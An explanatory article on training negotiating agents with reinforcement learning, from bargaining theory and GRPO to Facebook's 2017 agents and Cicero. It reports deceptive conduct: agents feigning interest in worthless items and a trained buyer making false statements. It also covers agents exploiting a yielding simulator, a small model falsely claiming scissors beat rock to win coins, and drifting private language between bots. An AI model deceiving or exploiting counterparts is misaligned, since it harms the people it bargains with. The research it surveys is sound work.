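# Reinforcement learning agents that negotiate, and the move from chat assistants to agents that act for users

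## Bargaining, reinforcement learning and how chat assistants are trained

A negotiating agent is an AI system that bargains over a price, a division of goods or a set of terms on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The other side, human or machine, is the counterpart. Researchers have been training neural networks to negotiate in ordinary language since at least 2017, often with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program has the system negotiate many times, scores each outcome with a number, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Other negotiating agents are general-purpose language models that someone has simply told, in a written prompt, to get a good price. Findings about one kind may not hold for the other, even though their transcripts can look alike.

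The first popular chat assistants only answered messages. Many of their successors also search, book, buy and write to people for the user. Negotiation is a demanding task for an agent because the other party wants something different from what the user wants.

### A sale with two private limits

Suppose someone selling a used bicycle will accept no less than $60, and a buyer will pay up to $100. These limits are called reservation prices, and each side normally keeps its own private. The prices between $60 and $100 make up the bargaining range (usually called the "zone of possible agreement" in negotiation textbooks). Any price inside it leaves both people better off than no sale.

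Suppose a buyer who will pay at most $100 and a seller who will accept no less than $60 settle on $75. The buyer's surplus is the $25 left below their limit, and the seller's is the $15 received above theirs. The total is $40 at any price they could agree on, so the buyer's share here is 62.5% and the seller's is 37.5%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an AI system bargains by its share of the surplus and by the deal rate, the proportion of negotiations that end in agreement. Both measures are needed because a buyer who refuses to go above $61 will get a large share of the surplus in the deals that close, but few will close.

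The range alone does not determine a price. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed the classic method for choosing one, starting from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other available outcome should be better for both parties. Two bargainers in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Removing options that nobody would have chosen should not change the result. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions, which is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, each measured from what that party would have without a deal. For the bicycle, the product is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 60), where *p* is the price. At $75 it is 25 × 15 = 375, and at $80 it reaches its maximum of 20 × 20 = 400. The Nash bargaining solution for this sale is therefore $80, which gives each side a gain of $20.

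Nash's solution is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the two bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. People haggling over a bicycle don't have that knowledge. Private information also prevents some worthwhile deals. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when reservation prices are private, no trading procedure can capture every worthwhile deal if it must be voluntary, give people reason to be honest and need no outside subsidy. A negotiator who sometimes fails to reach a deal that both sides could have accepted is therefore not necessarily a bad one.

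If the buyer's ceiling drops to $50, the range disappears and no price suits both sides. At $55 each side loses $5, and at $60 the seller breaks even but the buyer loses $10. The right outcome is no deal, so a high deal rate in such cases is a sign of failure. Neither side can see whether a range exists. Bergemann and colleagues built their simulated marketplace so that about 35% of the sales have no range, which means an agent that closes every time will sometimes close at a loss.

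When price is the only issue, one party's gain is the other's loss, but when there are several issues, both can do better than splitting the difference. Nash's example has two men, Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill owns a book that is worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack. Jack owns a pen that is worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill. If they swap, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Negotiators call this logrolling, which means trading concessions on terms one values less for gains on terms one values more. Bill's 8 and Jack's 3 are not on a common scale, so we can't conclude that Bill did better. One attraction of Nash's rule, which picks the bargain with the largest product of the two gains, is that doubling all of Jack's numbers would not change the result. In the full example, which has nine goods, the solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a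 toy and a knife.

Logrolling requires negotiators to know the other side's priorities as well as their own, according to *What is Logrolling?* from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. This gives each party a reason to ask questions and to answer them misleadingly. If Bill pretends to have little interest in the pen, he may give up less to get it.

### Learning from the outcome

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. A language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. The model itself is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An episode is one complete run of the task, here a negotiation from first offer to deal or breakdown. The reward is the number the system is trained to increase.

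For a bicycle buyer, the reward could be its share of the surplus, which would be 0.625 for a deal at $75. This is a verifiable reward because a program can calculate it from the price and the two reservation prices, without a human or AI judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer on a reward of this type in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

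Something then has to turn the number into changed behaviour. Most training of language models uses a policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces to one line. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient term is the direction of change in θ that makes this action more likely. *A*, the advantage, measures how much better the result was than expected. Training moves θ in that direction if *A* is positive and in the opposite direction if *A* is negative. Nobody shows the model the right action, so it has to find it by trial. A buyer that never opens at $65, for example, can't be reinforced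 for doing so.

"Better than expected" needs an expectation to compare with. A reward of 0.5 is good news if similar attempts earned 0 and poor news if they earned 0.8. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second model to predict the reward, and that second model is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It runs the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

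$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* is a reward, *G* the number of attempts and std their standard deviation. DeepSeek ran 64 attempts at each mathematics question. Four are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the buyer bargain for the same bicycle four times, with a reward of 0 when the talks break down:

| Outcome | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
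|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $68 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 1.39 |
| Deal at $80 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.51 |
| Breakdown | 0 | −0.325 | −0.95 |
| Breakdown | 0 | −0.325 | −0.95 |

The mean is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.34. The update makes everything the buyer wrote in the first negotiation more likely, does the same more weakly for the second, and makes what the buyer wrote in the two that broke down less likely.

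Since rewards are only compared within a group, the same reward can encourage an action in one group and discourage it in another. Suppose the buyer's ceiling is $50 and the program scores a loss-making deal at −1. If the buyer walks away three times and gives in once, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. Each walk-away then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the bad deal gets −1.73. A reward of 0 therefore encourages walking away here, although it discouraged it in the first group. If all four attempts earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to training.

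Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. If four deals earn rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last buyer did better by only 40 cents, yet its advantage is 1.73, more than the $68 deal earned in the table. Lambert describes this bias towards groups whose results hardly vary, along with a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. However, Dr. GRPO gives less weight to groups in which all but one attempt failed, and the model may have the most to learn from those groups.

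### One prompt, one reply, one score

A negotiating agent can be scored by the price it agrees, but no program can compute whether a chat assistant's wedding speech or explanation of the tides is any good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead scores replies with a learned estimate of which ones people prefer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the method that made reinforcement learning from human feedback famous. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives any reply a score. The difference between two replies' scores is the log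 odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a reply that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. During reinforcement learning, the model received a prompt, wrote one reply and got a score from the reward model, which ended the episode.

In symbols, for a prompt *x* and a reply *y*:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

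The first term is the preference score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π-ref, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. If the model has become ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write some reply, that reply costs it about 2.3β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had the same term. It is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. A model that optimises hard against a stand-in tends to find text that scores well without being good, and the penalty keeps it near writing that was sensible to begin with. (InstructGPT's main version had a further term, to preserve its performance on ordinary language tasks.)

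OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. But the feedback came from contractors judging text, not from users finding out whether the advice had helped them, and the InstructGPT paper acknowledges that a labeller's reading of a prompt might differ from what its writer meant. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

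Statisticians call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, then moves on to an unrelated situation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), many RLHF methods still treat prompts as independent in this way.

"Single-turn" describes how training assigns the reward, and an assistant trained this way can still hold a long conversation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual shortcut for conversational data, which is to take a dialogue of, say, five exchanges, give the model everything before the last reply as context, and score only the last reply. The model therefore sees long conversations in training, but it isn't rewarded or penalized for how they unfolded, and the earlier replies came from another model or an older version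 of itself. Once people use it, the earlier replies are its own, mistakes included, and it has had little training in continuing from those. The paper calls this mismatch covariate shift.

Scoring each reply separately can penalise useful clarifying questions. "Which country are you filing taxes in?" is a disappointing reply on its own, and a reply-level score may mark it down even if it saves the user an hour later. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, traces how researchers moved from scoring single replies to optimising whole conversations, partly with rewards that account for later turns.

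Current assistants are also trained with more than single-turn RLHF. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and RLHF is one of several components, alongside verifiable rewards for tasks like mathematics and code. Developers do not publish the full details of this training, so outsiders cannot tell how much each component contributes to a given product's behaviour.

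### When the other side answers back

To train for a whole conversation, the objective has to contain the other party. Gao and colleagues write *x*₁ for the opening message, *y*₁ for the model's reply, *x*₂ for what comes back, and so on up to turn *H*. With *s* for the transcript so far:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_H,y_H) \,\big], \qquad y_h \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_h), \quad x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot\mid s_h, y_h)$$

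The new symbol is *T*, the process that produces the other party's next message. It depends on what the model has just written, it is partly random, and training does not change it. When *H* is 1, *T* drops out, which leaves the single-turn objective without its drift penalty. Gao and colleagues had a user in mind as the other party, but the formula also describes bargaining if the other party is a seller. Liu and colleagues set up their buyer's training this way, with the seller as part of the environment.

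The reward in this formula arrives once, at the end. A more general version appears in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of training methods for agents. It adds up rewards from every step *t* and multiplies each by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

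In this formula, *T* is the number of steps. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one, so a developer who chooses that value makes the agent somewhat impatient when it bargains. If the agent is rewarded only for the final deal, every term except the last is zero.

The number of turns and the source of the reward are separate choices. Training on mathematics problems usually involves one answer, which a program checks. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) instead uses many turns and bases the reward on preferences between two entire conversations. Negotiation allows both many turns and a verifiable reward, which helps to explain its appeal to researchers.

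Credit assignment, or working out which step earned the reward, is the first thing to get harder. If a buyer closes at $68 after eight rounds, the reason may be the low opening offer, the remark about the scratched frame, or the seller's wish to be rid of the bicycle, but training uses only a single number. GRPO with a single final reward gives every token in the episode the same advantage, so a foolish remark in a winning negotiation becomes more likely along with the clever ones. This tends to average out because foolish remarks also appear in losing negotiations, but it takes thousands of episodes. Gao and colleagues get a sharper signal by returning to a point in a transcript and continuing from there twice, with two different replies. The difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply was than the other at that point. This works with a simulated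 partner, but a human seller won't replay an earlier round.

In a negotiation, the seller's next message depends on the buyer's last offer, so the policy affects which situations it learns from, whereas single-turn RLHF draws the next prompt from a fixed collection regardless of what the model just wrote. A buyer that opens at $20 and drives sellers off gets little practice at closing. The buyer also adapts to the partner it trains against. If the training seller always gives in at the third refusal, the buyer will learn to refuse three times, which may be worthless against anyone else. Self-play replaces the fixed partner with copies of the model, which change as training goes on. Bergemann and colleagues list a changing counterpart among the complications that single-turn training lacks, along with a growing transcript and a reward that has to cover both correct use of the software and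 the quality of the deal.

The last difference is that a chat assistant receives text from the user it is supposed to help, while a negotiating agent also receives text from someone who, inside the bargaining range, gains a dollar for every dollar the principal loses. A claim such as "I can't go below $90, I paid more than that myself" may or may not be true. The two sides' interests still overlap, because both lose if talks collapse when a deal was possible. Earlier studies found that general-purpose models accept loss-making deals. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to training that rewarded fluency and agreeableness, whereas bargaining requires holding a numerical limit under pressure. Their explanation is plausible but hard to separate from other causes in models whose training is secret.

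A surplus reward also measures only the principal's money. Unless someone adds other terms, it does not account for whether the agent lied to get the price or was so unpleasant that the seller will never deal with the principal again.

### Assistants, agents and hybrids

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* divides a model's outputs into text, which is meant to be read and changes nothing directly, and actions, which fetch information through a tool or change something outside the model. The everyday terms roughly match this division. A chat assistant answers a user's messages and takes no action outside the conversation. An agent pursues a task over many steps, acting through tools or on other parties. A hybrid product answers questions in chat and can also act for the user.

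A chat assistant asked about the bicycle might suggest an opening offer of $65 and draft a polite message for the buyer to send. An agent sends the message itself, reads the answer, makes a counter-offer and commits the buyer's money. A hybrid does either, depending on what the user asks.

In bargaining, an agent that only exchanges messages with a seller is still acting on another party, because a message such as "Fine, I'll take it for $75" may bind the buyer. It can also be hard to tell whether a price in free conversation is an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues dealt with this by giving their agents separate commands for sending a message, making an offer, and accepting or rejecting one, so that only the offer, accept and reject commands count towards a deal.

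All three terms describe how people use a system, regardless of how it was trained. A model trained only on single replies becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a payment tool. Developers can also use a model trained extensively on many-turn tasks just to answer questions in a chat window.

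## Facebook's "Deal or No Deal" agents, 2017

Before 2017, programs that negotiated in ordinary language usually translated each message into one of a fixed set of moves and then chose a move in reply. In June 2017, a group from Facebook's AI laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology released neural networks that generated each message directly from the words of the conversation so far. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how the group trained these networks, first on conversations between people and then with reinforcement learning. Researchers still use the paper's negotiation game, and most of the problems the group ran into have come up again.

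### The game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and divide it by exchanging messages. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth to them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. Once a player signals that they have a deal, both separately record what they think they agreed. Both score 0 if the records conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

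In an invented example, Ann and Ben negotiate over two books, one hat and three balls. Ann values each book at 1 point, the hat at 5 and each ball at 1. Ben values each book at 2, the hat at 3 and each ball at 1.

| Ann takes | Ben takes | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, three balls | Two books | 8 | 4 |
| Hat, one ball | Two books, two balls | 6 | 6 |
| Hat | Two books, three balls | 5 | 7 |
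| Two books, three balls | Hat | 5 | 3 |

The last split is wasteful, since both players would do better with the second. The other three are Pareto optimal, meaning neither player can gain unless the other loses. Both players score 0 if they fail to agree, so Nash's rule selects the split with the highest product of the two scores, which is 6–6. Neither player can see the table, and to reach this split Ben has to give up the hat, which he would quite like, in return for books that Ann hardly wants.

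Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents a conversation to play against each other, plus a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score. The workers produced 5,808 dialogues, 80% of which ended in agreement. The dialogues averaged about seven turns of seven or eight words each.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and rollouts

In the first stage, a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, learned to imitate the human dialogues by predicting each next word from one player's item values and the conversation so far. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. One reason, according to Lewis and colleagues, is that there are few ways to say yes and many ways to make a counter-offer, so "deal" is often more probable than any particular counter-offer, even when a counter-offer would earn more.

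In the second stage, two copies of this network bargained with each other over 4,086 simulated conversations. One copy learned from its scores through REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, and the other stayed frozen. In slightly simplified form, the credit for the word at position *t* in a dialogue of *T* words was:

$$R_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

Here *r* is the learner's final score, μ is the running average of its earlier scores, and γ is 0.95. The first word of a 50-word dialogue therefore gets about 8% of the credit that the last word gets. After every four such updates, the researchers made one imitation update on the human dialogues to keep the network's English intact. They called the procedure self-play, although the partner stayed frozen.

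The third technique, the rollout, changes how the agent picks a message without changing the network. Before each turn, the network drafts ten candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' lines, which it can do because it learned to predict both during imitation training. The program averages the scores of the five endings, giving less weight to those in which the two players might record different deals, and sends the candidate with the highest average. Rollouts work with either the imitation network or the one adjusted by reinforcement learning.

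### Better deals, and fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested four variants on new scenarios, against the imitation model and against Mechanical Turk workers who thought they were talking to another person. Each pair of scores lists the agent's points first, and failed negotiations count as 0.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deal rate | Score against people | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
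| Imitation only | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the agent with both additions did best on every measure. Against people, it reached a deal only 57% of the time. Those deals were worth 8.0 points to it on average, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent, but the negotiations that ended without a deal cancelled the gain. Its human partners scored much lower than the imitation agent's did, and the two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 with the imitation agent to 8.8.

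Facebook announced that its best agent had matched human negotiators. That agent did outscore the people it faced, by 4.6 to 4.2, but the plain imitation agent had scored 4.7. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with people holds only for completed deals. Over all negotiations, only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning scored higher than the imitation agent.

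The frozen model used as the training partner tended to yield when the learner rephrased the same demand turn after turn, so the learner did this more. People, however, often preferred scoring nothing to giving in. The agents also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from the human data that such words usually come just before the end of a conversation.

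### Feigned interest

In one negotiation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent with both additions, while four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. It asked for everything except the ball, and its human partner refused. The agent then asked for only the hats, which looked like a large concession but did not lower its score. It scored 10 and the partner scored 6.

Nobody had programmed this tactic. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive. The human players had mostly been honest, so an imitation model would seldom write a misleading demand. Rollouts and reinforcement learning favour whatever leads to points, honest or not. (The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 went further and made false statements.)

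It is less clear whether the agent was reasoning about its partner's beliefs, as the word "deceive" suggests. A system with no notion of beliefs could also benefit from asking for nearly everything and then retreating, and the transcript would look the same. The distinction makes little difference to the partner, who gave up the hats in return for items the agent didn't want.

### The "secret language"

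Lewis and colleagues froze one of the two copies because the conversations drifted away from English when both were learning. The reward required only that the two networks record the same split, and two networks that change together can attach any meaning to any string of words. In an example from Kahn (2026), *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, one bot would write "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the other bot the rest.

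The press picked this up at the end of July 2017. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented their own language, and other outlets implied that the researchers had panicked. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) was debunking the story by 1 August. The researchers had changed the training set-up because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and then continued their work. Facebook's announcement in June had already described the drift and the remedy. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) pointed out that the bots belonged to a research project and were never available to Facebook's users.

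This kind of language drift makes it hard to read what two agents say to each other, but it can happen without any intention to hide. Freezing the partner kept the language readable but left the agent with an opponent that was too easy to beat.

### Separating strategy from wording

Reinforcement learning on individual words changes an agent's English as well as its bargaining. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that separates bargaining from wording. The system first reduces an incoming message such as "How about 150?" to a short code, propose(price=150). A small network then chooses the code for the reply, such as a counter-offer of $245, and reinforcement learning adjusts only this choice. A third component finds a suitable sentence in a collection of human dialogues and fills in the price.

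To test the system on more realistic haggling, He and colleagues collected 6,682 conversations in which pairs of workers bargained over items from Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. This dataset, CraigslistBargain, includes sob stories, offers of free delivery and requests to throw in a couple of films with a DVD player. When the researchers trained a word-level agent to maximise its own gain, three sentences made up 82% of its output. People rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.8 for the agent that chose codes. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the word-level method, because He and colleagues left out the imitation updates that Facebook had used to keep its agents' language from degrading.

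The code-based agent had better wording but still would not change its price, and it closed only 22% of its sales, compared with 31% for the word-level agent. A version without reinforcement learning, which used a hand-written rule to split the difference between the two latest offers, closed 75% and seemed more human. Its prices were less favourable, but if every failed sale counts as −1, as it did in training, its average score is about −0.08, compared with about −0.56 for the code-based agent.

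Hand-written codes work for prices but less well for open-ended conversation. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained a network to learn its own codes. In the version that worked best on Facebook's game, one network picks ten symbols for each message, each with 20 possible values, and a second network turns them into a sentence. Reinforcement learning changes only the first network. An episode then has one decision per message instead of one per word, which makes it easier to work out which decision earned the reward.

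Against a simulated partner, the two approaches scored about the same, with 7.6 points for word-level training and 7.3 for whole messages. However, the word-level agent used only five different messages across all the test scenarios, while the message-level agent used 202, including questions about what its partner wanted. The word-level agent had learned that the simulator would give in if the agent insisted on the hat and the ball often enough. Zhao and colleagues did not test these agents with people, so the results do not show whether human partners would have walked away less often from the message-level agent.

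### Partners who walk away

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of the overly agreeable training partner. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a partner model that imitates them learns to agree to almost anything. In one of the paper's examples, it accepts a split that gives it no points. An agent that practises against such a partner has no reason to learn to compromise.

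They tried two remedies. One was a reward that penalises unequal outcomes, which they took from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With *x* for the agent's points and *y* for the partner's, it was:

$$U = x - 0.75\,\max(0,\,y-x) - 0.75\,\max(0,\,x-y)$$

Under this reward Ann's 8–4 split is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to her, less than the 6 she gets from the even split. The other remedy kept the selfish reward but replaced the training partner with an agent that was itself stubborn, and scored any conversation that reached 20 messages as a breakdown. Each version then played about 100 people. Four of the six combinations show the pattern:

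| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |

The first row is Facebook's original training method. The third uses the same reward, yet the agent reached more deals and its human partners did much better, apparently because it had trained against an opponent that wouldn't give in. So the breakdowns depended on what the agent experienced in training as well as on its selfishness. The differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant, though, and the firmer finding is that the original method was bad for the people negotiating with the agent.

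Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent against a partner that kept changing, which might have taught it to negotiate with different kinds of people. But training became unstable, as it had for Facebook.

### Large language models in the same game

The networks of 2017 had seen little English outside the game, whereas a large language model is already fluent before it trains on the game, which might protect it from drift. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested this in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT. They had the model play 500 games against itself, kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained it to imitate them, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. Unlike a policy gradient, this method doesn't train the model to avoid its failures.

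GPT-3.5's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 points a game against itself, and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. Its messages stayed intelligible, although its vocabulary shrank. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a private code to develop, or that stronger language models may be less prone to developing one.

Most of the model's gain came from learning to finish the game. The share of its games against itself that ended in a valid agreement rose from 7% to 96% over training. Early games failed partly because the model made up items or lost track of their values. When Liao and colleagues counted only the games that ended in a valid agreement, the model's scores against people did not improve over the rounds of training. They also tried rewarding the model for its own points minus its opponent's, which made the game zero-sum. With that reward, it improved in self-play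 but not against a different model, GPT-4.

The share of messages with false or inconsistent content fell from 27% to 6%, and Liao and colleagues contrast this drop with the deception seen in 2017. But they checked only for misstated values, impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement, so they would not have caught an agent that demanded books worth nothing to it in order to concede them later.

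More recent training has taught models recognisable tactics. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, trained a model with seven billion parameters on this game and five other negotiations. It used a predictor trained to estimate the final result from the transcript and a candidate reply, without simulating the rest of the conversation as rollouts do. GRPO then used that estimate as the reward for each reply. On new Deal or No Deal scenarios, the average return rose from 0.52 to 0.70, on a scale where 5 points count as 1 and each extra turn reduces the return by 10%. The trained model revealed its own values less often, made more use of what its partner disclosed, and learned logrolling. Its partner was a fixed, untrained copy of the same model, so the study can't show whether people would tolerate negotiating with the trained model.

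Researchers can now also train language models while both sides keep learning. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which includes a game of trading five resources, credits SPIRAL as the first system to do this fully online over many turns. Models trained this way may keep their language intelligible but can still learn to bargain badly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used self-play with GRPO to train several models in games about splitting items. In one game, both players know all the values and submit claims, and if the claims exceed the supply, the program divides the items in proportion to them. The models learned to claim everything, including items worth 1 to them and 10 to the other player. The game requires no agreement, so players can't punish greed by walking away, and the result may not carry over to games where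 they can.

In another of their games, a hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values a set of coins more. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they ran at low reasoning effort. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, which the larger model accepted.

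Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the learner's advantage at each step:

$$A^{\text{own}}_t + \beta\gamma\, A^{\text{other}}_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^{\text{own}}_k$$

The sum is positive if the learner has recently done better than expected, and training then also reinforces moves that help the other player. If the learner has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training discourages those moves. The resulting agents cooperate with cooperative partners and retaliate against greedy ones. In the claims game they averaged about 110 points against themselves, compared with 82.5 for agents that always claim everything. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents. The method also needs both players' rewards during training, which are easy to get in a laboratory game, but a real counterpart would normally keep them private.

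## Cicero, the Diplomacy player of 2022

In November 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, presented Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in ordinary English. Facebook's 2017 agents had learned wording and strategy together in one network, but Cicero's designers separated the two and used reinforcement learning only for strategy.

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Equal forces usually block each other, so a player who wants to advance needs support from someone else's units. Agreements are not binding, so a neighbour who promised support may attack instead. Most games end without an outright winner. When that happened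 in the league where Meta tested Cicero, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Four survivors with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres would score about 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%.

### Why self-play was not enough

In a balanced game between two players with opposed interests, such as chess, self-play with enough computing power can find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. This guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. Two drivers who only meet each other can settle on the left side of the road as easily as the right, but their choice fails when they meet drivers who use the opposite side.

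An earlier agent, DORA, had this problem. It learned "no-press" Diplomacy, which has no conversation, purely by self-play. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), DORA was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, a single agent trained on human data lost badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six such agents. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked only with copies of itself. Self-play with conversation also risks language drift, as in Facebook's experiments.

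### Planning that stays close to human play

Cicero's remedy builds on piKL, a planning method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe it, the method assumes that each player *i* wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do:

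$$U_i = u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here *u* is the expected result when everyone follows the policies π, and τ is a model that imitates human players, given the board and the messages so far. The last term measures how far a player's policy departs from that imitation, and λ sets how much this matters. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty. For a given forecast of the other players, the best compromise is:

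$$\pi_i(a) \;\propto\; \tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q_i(a)/\lambda\big)$$

where *Q* is the expected value of action *a*. Suppose that people in England's position, after the conversation so far, keep their promise 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. At 0.1 it is 40%, and at 0.01 an attack is almost certain. Each player's best move depends on everyone else's, so the program repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

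Cicero then picks its own orders by a similar rule, but with λ at only 0.003. If people would choose one order a tenth as often as another, Cicero still prefers it once its estimated value is more than 0.007 higher. Cicero therefore relies on human habits much more when it predicts the other players' orders than when it chooses its own. The imitation model also takes the conversations as input, so this small term is what pulls Cicero's orders towards what it has discussed with its partners.

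Reinforcement learning trained Cicero to estimate how good a position is. Copies of its planner played one another without talking, because simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Throughout, a fixed model that imitated human players kept the copies' play close to human play. That model had learned from human games in which allies coordinated moves in conversation, so the copies still learned from positions in which players cooperate.

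Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a position in which Cicero, playing France, has proposed a truce to England. If England agrees and asks France to pull back its fleet, Cicero predicts an English withdrawal with 85% probability and pulls back. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees on condition that France also vacates Kiel and Holland, the planner rejects that extra demand because it would leave France too exposed. Cicero estimates what people usually do after such a message and whether the sender would gain by doing something else, but it never classifies the message as true or false.

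### From a plan to a message

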